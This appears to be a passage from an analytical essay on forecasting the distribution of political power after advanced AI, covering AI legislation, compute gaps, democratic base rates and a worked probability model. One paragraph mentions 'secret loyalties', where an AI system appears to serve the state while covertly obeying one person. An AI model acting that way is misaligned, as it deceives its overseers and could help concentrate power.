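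A country's form of government seems to affect whether these companies have political power of their own. Cupać and colleagues describe technology companies in democracies as a "quasi-governing class" because they control much of public debate without being elected. Chinese companies such as Alibaba and Tencent also became very rich, but they have had to give the Communist Party data on request and promote its views. Some public bodies in democracies try to avoid depending on private suppliers. Matthias Leese interviewed staff at 12 German and Swiss police departments and found that officers often preferred to build their own crime-prediction tools because they distrusted companies and could not see how commercial products worked.

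### Congress and local voters

American voters and politicians have started to push back, mostly without changing the law on advanced AI. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, the publication Transformer described three major proposals before Congress as of 4 December 2026. None had become law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests and let the government block dangerous models, while leaving stronger state laws in place. They differ in other ways:

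- The FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.
- The MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before they release an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a draft, would put government evaluators inside companies and make developers liable when their models harm others in ways nobody intended. It would also let the government require limits on how fast AI's abilities grow.

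Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start. At METR's rate, the length of tasks AI can complete would double five times in that period, from 27 hours to about 860, or roughly five months of full-time work. Nobody knows whether that pace will last, but a regulator designed for the models of 2026 might have to oversee very different ones by the time it starts work.

Local voters have acted faster. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) reports that on 3 November they sided against data centres in almost every ballot measure on the issue. CNBC counted 41 measures in 10 states. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers* (2026).

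The votes show that formal power over land still matters, as it did for London's electricity companies. But opponents mostly complained about electricity bills, water and air pollution, so we can't tell from the results how voters want to divide power over AI. A company that loses in one town can build in another, or in a country where nobody gets a vote. If enough companies chose such countries, local democracy could shift computing power towards less open countries.

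In the United States, the pattern for firms and states is so far closest to persistence, because Congress has the same formal powers as before and has not used them to take control of the leading AI companies. That could change quickly, as it did for utility holding companies in 1935. Congress acted then only after a financial crash, so the current bills are weak evidence of what it would do after a serious AI accident.

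### Are gaps between countries growing?

The United States has a very large lead in computing power. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026), Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres, has about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world. China has plenty of energy, but Huawei makes too few chips, and its best ones use energy less efficiently.

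This compares only two sites, and China could have many smaller ones. The gap in computing power is also much larger than the gap in models, since Kimi K3.1 Pro is only about three months behind. A forecaster who looked only at data centres would underrate China's models, though China might be able to run fewer copies of them than the models alone would suggest.

Most countries have neither large data centres nor leading models, so for them it is more useful to ask how many people use AI. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) estimated that 24.7% of working-age people in the Global North, the richer part of the world, used AI in the second half of 2025, compared with 14.1% in the Global South. In the first half of the year, the figures were 22.9% and 13.1%. The gap therefore grew from 9.8 to 10.6 percentage points, but people in the North were about 1.75 times as likely to use AI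 in both periods.

Income and internet access explain adoption better than political openness does. In the same estimates, 64% of working-age people in the United Arab Emirates used AI, compared with 28% in the United States. The Emirates are a rich autocracy whose government has spent heavily on chips and training. Nagar and Eaves note that 2.2 billion people are still offline. But high use does not by itself give a country power if its people depend on foreign companies that can raise prices or cut them off.

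Nagar and Eaves expect AI to widen the differences between countries' institutions. They compare it to the Black Death, which killed 30–50% of Europeans and made workers scarce. In Eastern Europe, lords used their power to hold down wages, and serfdom grew stronger. In Western Europe, workers gained and feudalism weakened. (AI could instead reduce the demand for workers, so the comparison is more useful for understanding how institutions diverge than for predicting who would gain.) They give four reasons to expect a similar split now: AI affects many industries in different ways, it develops faster than laws do, access to it is very unequal, and governments disagree about what it is. Britain, for example, set up an institute to test advanced models for dangers, while other governments are still trying to get their citizens online.

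Nagar and Eaves's argument is mainly about differences in laws and public agencies, which may or may not lead to differences in power. A country can copy another's AI regulator in a few years, but copying another's chip industry is much harder. They also expect much less divergence if AI improves slowly and spreads quickly, because governments would have time to learn from each other.

So far, AI has improved quickly, downloadable models have followed within months, and computing power has stayed in a few countries. This mixture fits neither scenario neatly. The distribution of computing power looks like amplification, since countries that were already rich and technically advanced have built most of the data centres, while access to models is closer to levelling. Which matters more depends on what people need AI for. A health ministry could translate medical advice with a downloaded model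 and a few servers, but a government that wanted millions of AI workers would have to build data centres or rent them abroad.

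## How to forecast the distribution of power after advanced AI

A forecaster who is unsure which view is right can work out what each implies for a particular country, then weight the results by how plausible each view seems. The illustrative example below does this for citizens and rulers in an open country. Only its base rate comes from data.

### Choosing an outcome and a date

A forecast should be specific enough that people who disagree about AI can later agree on whether it came true. For example, a forecaster could ask "Will V-Dem class this country as a democracy every year until the end of 2040?" instead of "Will AI weaken democracy?", which is too vague. Forecasts of economic concentration could take their thresholds from 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, which reports that no country earns more than a quarter of world output and no company earns as much as 1%.

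Small details in the wording of a forecasting question can determine whether an event counts. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey that closed on 10 June 2026, experts gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days later, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. This was a clear case of a state using its power over an AI company, but it did not count because Anthropic had already released the models.

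A forecast for a calendar date also combines the question of when advanced AI arrives with the question of how it changes politics. If AI compresses a century of technical progress into a decade, as predicted in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a forecast for 2040 could describe a country before the main changes or long after them. Forecasters can add a second question whose date depends on AI progress, such as five years after AI can do most jobs.

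### How often do democracies last?

V-Dem reports that 54% of democracies have had no backsliding since 1994, and that roughly 80% of those that began to decline broke down. Together, these figures imply that about 63% avoided a breakdown. But 42% of the declining democracies broke down and later recovered, so about 83% were democratic at the end of the period.

The example requires the country to stay democratic throughout. A 63% chance of surviving about thirty years means a yearly risk of collapse of roughly 1.5%, which gives an average democracy an 81% chance of lasting the fourteen years to the end of 2040. This estimate is slightly high, because many democracies began after 1994 and faced the risk for fewer years.

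Rich, old democracies have broken down much less often. In Good Authority, the political scientist Daniel Treisman used income, growth, political history and neighbouring countries to estimate the yearly risk of breakdown. His estimate for the United States in 2016 was less than 1 in 3,000, or under 0.5% over fourteen years. He argues in *Is democracy in danger?* (2021) that recent backsliding is not historically unusual and that the economic characteristics of today's democracies explain it well.

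His model is better at ranking countries than at predicting a crisis. It put the risk in Weimar Germany in 1932 at 78 times the American figure, but that German risk was still less than 3% a year, and German democracy collapsed within months. Other forecasters have estimated a much higher risk for the United States. On 8 October 2025, forecasters on the site Metaculus put the chance that the country would not be a democracy by 2030 at 25%.

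Very low estimates of the risk that a democracy fails are also less certain than they look. Skeptonomics' *Data Doesn't Rule Out Democratic Backsliding in the US* criticises an estimate of 1 in 1.8 million by the political scientists Little and Przeworski for ignoring the margin of error and treating every year of democracy as an independent case. If 40 independent democracies each had a 7% risk of failing over fourteen years, all 40 would still survive about one time in twenty.

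The choice of data matters most for a country whose democracy has just started to decline. By V-Dem's figures, such a country has a 20% chance of avoiding breakdown, but *Why Democracies Survive* finds that democracies that backslide have survived more often than they have broken down. The findings probably differ partly because V-Dem counts only declines above a certain size.

### The worked example

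An average democracy has an 81% base rate of staying open. The record of electricity and mobile money is a reason to adjust this rate for who controls the technology, although it does not show how large the adjustment should be. The adjustment is easiest to make with odds, which are about 4.3 to 1 for a chance of 81%. If several independent companies supply the country's AI, a forecaster might multiply the odds by 1.3, which raises the chance of staying open to 85%. If the only supplier takes orders from the head of government, the forecaster might halve the odds, which lowers the chance to 68%.

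Someone who cannot choose between amplification and levelling can average the estimates under each at this stage. With equal weights, 90% under amplification and 80% under levelling also average to 85%.

This 85% applies only if past relations still hold. The labour-dependence argument is a reason to doubt that they will, so the forecaster needs a second estimate for the case in which they don't. Suppose it is 50%. No historical record supports this number, which mainly reflects ignorance.

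The forecaster must then decide how likely that case is. AI would have to make most workers, soldiers and officials unnecessary before 2040, and the country's openness would have to depend on the need for them. If the first has a 50% chance and the second has a 60% chance given the first, history fails with a probability of 30%. The forecast is:

*0.7 × 85% + 0.3 × 50% = 74.5%*

New evidence changes the weights. Suppose the share of government revenue from wage taxes falls by a quarter within five years. The forecaster had thought this 40% likely if history fails as a guide and 20% likely if it does not. The odds that history fails double from 3:7 to 6:7, which raises the probability of failure from 30% to about 46% and lowers the forecast to about 69%.

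If five years pass without such a fall, the probability that historical patterns stop holding drops to about 24% and the forecast rises to about 76%. A forecaster who updates only on alarming events will therefore become too pessimistic.

A forecaster can also easily count the same evidence twice. Labour's share of income and wage tax revenue will usually fall together. If the forecaster treats them as two independent signs, each twice as likely if history is a poor guide than if it is a good one, the 30% rises to 63% instead of 46%.

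### Which number matters most?

A ten-point change in the base rate moves the forecast by more than the same change in either of the other inputs. But the base rate is also the number with the most data behind it. The ranges below are rough guesses at how far reasonable people might disagree:

| Input | Value in the example | Effect of raising it by 10 points | Reasonable range | Forecast over that range |
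|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of staying open if history is a guide | 85% | +7 points | 80–99% | 71–84% |
| Chance of staying open if history fails | 50% | +3 points | 20–80% | 65.5–83.5% |
| Chance that history fails | 30% | −3.5 points | 10–60% | 81.5–64% |

Over these ranges, the two inputs about history failing as a guide matter most. More research on printing or electricity would narrow neither range much. Research on why some governments still share power with citizens whose taxes or labour they barely need would be more useful.

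The forecast for a closed country may depend little on the chance that history is a poor guide. If the country has an 80% chance of staying closed when history is a good guide and a 90% chance when it is not, then a 30% chance that history is a poor guide gives a forecast of 83%. Doubling that chance to 60% raises the forecast only to 86%. The dispute over labour dependence therefore matters mostly for forecasts about democracies.

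### Signs that would separate the views

Four measurements could help forecasters update, provided they write down beforehand what they expect under each view:

| Sign | If existing institutions decide | If the technology decides | If the struggle over it decides | If history fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour's share of income | Falls least where workers already have votes and unions | Falls by similar amounts wherever people use AI in similar ways | Changes after strikes, elections or new laws | Falls steeply in most countries, and openness later falls too |
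| State's reliance on wage taxes | Falls, but parliaments in open countries keep control of the new revenue | Falls wherever AI does much of the work | Depends on who wins the fight over taxing AI profits | Falls, and governments respond less to voters |
| People needed to run armed forces | Falls, but courts and parliaments keep their authority over the rest | Falls, and power moves to whoever can afford the machines | Depends on new rules about who may command them | Falls, and rulers have less reason to seek public consent |
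| Competition among AI suppliers | Follows each country's existing approach to monopolies | Stays low if the best models need huge data centres | Can change quickly after a court case or a nationalisation | Does little to restore ordinary people's bargaining power |

The first three signs mainly show whether AI is replacing people. A fall in labour's share of income is consistent with every view, so it would only be strong evidence that historical patterns no longer hold if openness then declined in countries whose institutions would normally have protected it. The best evidence against the labour-dependence argument would be a democracy that got most of its revenue from AI companies but whose voters could still remove the government and change those companies' taxes.

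Forecasters also need to compare each sign with its earlier trend. Many rich democracies cut their armies after the Cold War and remained democratic, so a smaller army is weak evidence on its own that democracy is at risk. Their history also counts somewhat against von Knebel's argument that the need for soldiers supported democracy, although these governments still needed workers and taxpayers.

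National averages might not show the danger of a coup. If a government automated only its capital's garrison and its intelligence service, labour's share of income would not change. Staffing figures would not show what Forethought calls "secret loyalties" either, where an AI system appears to serve the state but obeys one person. To assess this risk, forecasters would have to find out who can change the instructions of military AI and who can inspect them.

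When forecasting competition, it helps to choose in advance the events that would change the forecast. Brandt and Segal, in *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, asked foreign policy experts what would change their predictions. More than 60% thought nationalisation of a leading AI company, or a serious accident, would concentrate the ability to build the best models. More than 65% thought a major open release would spread it.

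An index of AI's political risks can be a poor test of competing views if its design assumes one of them. *AI amplified democratic backsliding*, a pilot study of 27 countries, deliberately scores authoritarian states worse than democracies with the same AI capabilities. Its scores would show a wider gap between open and closed countries even if AI did not widen that gap.

### What forecasters expect so far

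The most relevant published forecast comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, which asked AI experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records) how many of the ten largest economies would be authoritarian. The Economist Intelligence Unit's democracy index, which the forecast uses, classes only two of the ten, China and Russia, as authoritarian. The median expert and the median superforecaster both expected the number to stay at about two through 2040.

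The experts were more worried about a scenario in which AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks by 2030. In that case, the median expert gave a roughly 25% chance that two or more of the eight democracies on the list would become authoritarian by 2040, and a 5% chance that five or more would. The eight are the United States, Germany, Japan, Britain, India, France, Italy and Canada.

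If all eight countries faced the same risk independently, a 25% chance of losing at least two would imply a risk of about 12% for each and about a 6% chance of losing three or more, close to the experts' 5%. Their risks are probably correlated, though, so 12% is only a rough estimate.

The worked example is much more pessimistic. If AI were certain to make most people's work unnecessary, the chance that history fails as a guide would rise to 60% and the country's chance of staying open would fall to 64%. The forecasts differ partly because the eight countries are mostly rich, long-established democracies, while the example starts from an average one. The index also has a category for hybrid regimes, so a country could stop being a democracy without counting as authoritarian. Democracy Without Borders reports that only seven countries changed category in 2025, and that only Angola became authoritarian.

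The starting level may not fully explain the experts' 12% risk. A forecaster might give a rich democracy a 99% chance of surviving if history is a good guide, and agree that there is a 60% chance it won't be under rapid progress. To match the experts' 12%, that forecaster would have to give the democracy an 81% chance of surviving if history is not a good guide. The experts may therefore think that democracies could survive without needing most of their people, or doubt that this need ever mattered much.

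Forecasts about concentration are harder to compare. In Brandt and Segal's survey, conducted between April and June 2026, 46% of respondents expected two or three actors to control the development of the best AI in 2035, while 54% expected dozens to be able to build it. These are shares of respondents, not probabilities. Only 10% gave answers near the middle of the scale, so an average would describe a view that few held. Respondents aged 35 to 49 were more likely to expect concentration (61%) than those aged 65 or over (32%). Nearly 70% of all respondents thought AI companies would gain more political influence than any other non-state group.

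*Paths to extreme power concentration* (2026), by the pseudonymous writer nonplus, makes a more extreme forecast. It gives a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people will end up controlling humanity's future, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and reliably does what its controllers intend. Someone who thought there was a 50% chance that both assumptions hold would put the risk at 11.5%, plus any risk from worlds where either is false.

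Most of the 23% involves a head of government, either an autocrat whose country overtakes the democracies in AI or a democratic leader who allies with a leading company. Routes that involve only company leaders total about 8%, because a company would have to get past its own government. The numbers combine gut estimates with a model whose inputs are also gut estimates, so the ranking of the routes is more useful than the total.

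### How errors about pace would carry over

All these forecasts depend on how fast AI will improve, and forecasters have recently made large mistakes about that. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts also underestimated it, and company leaders slightly overestimated it.

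Todd's own predictions were bolder than most but still too low. He expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. AI had already scored 40% by the end of 2025, and it reached 94% by September 2026. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open mathematical problem was about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years.

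In the worked example, the forecaster's view of the pace of AI progress sets the 50% chance that AI will make most people's work unnecessary by 2040. Raising that chance to 80% raises the probability that history fails as a guide from 30% to 48%, and lowers the forecast from 74.5% to about 68%. Raising it to 100% lowers the forecast only to 64% if the other inputs stay the same. Even a forecaster who gets the pace right therefore still has to judge whether openness depends on people being needed.

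A forecaster should also be careful about correcting the 50% by as much as the mathematics forecasts were wrong. Todd notes that he and most other forecasters correctly expected AI to have little effect on GDP and employment by now. Most expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%, a much smaller error than in the mathematics forecasts. The political argument depends mainly on whether employers and governments replace people with AI, and replacement can lag well behind what the best models can do.

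Short-term forecasts of AI's abilities have been better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median prediction of 40% on FrontierMath for the end of 2025 was almost exactly right, although forecasters underestimated the score on a cybersecurity test by 20 percentage points. Someone forecasting for 2040 could therefore keep the long-range question but revise their estimate of the pace of AI progress every year.

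The political inputs may deserve even less confidence. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo 2026) reviews *What 2026 Looks Like*, a set of predictions that Daniel Kokotajlo published in 2021. He was right about chatbots, AI agents and the cost of training, but wrong that the internet would split into separate ideological networks. *AI 2027*, a later scenario he helped write, has been roughly on track technically but wrong about who would hold power over AI in China. In the scenario, China brings its AI companies under central control by mid-2026, but DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai still compete with one another.

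AI systems may eventually make better estimates. According to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), they now match or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, but researchers do not yet know how well they handle conditional ones, such as what would happen to a democracy *if* AI replaced most workers. The worked example depends on two conditional forecasts, one that assumes history remains a guide and one that assumes it does not. Events can test at most one of them, because only one of those assumptions can turn out to be true.

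Until then, forecasters can at least check whether an AI system's answers are consistent. They could ask it for the country's overall chance of staying open, and separately for the three inputs. If it gives 90% overall but its inputs imply 74.5%, at least one of its answers is wrong.
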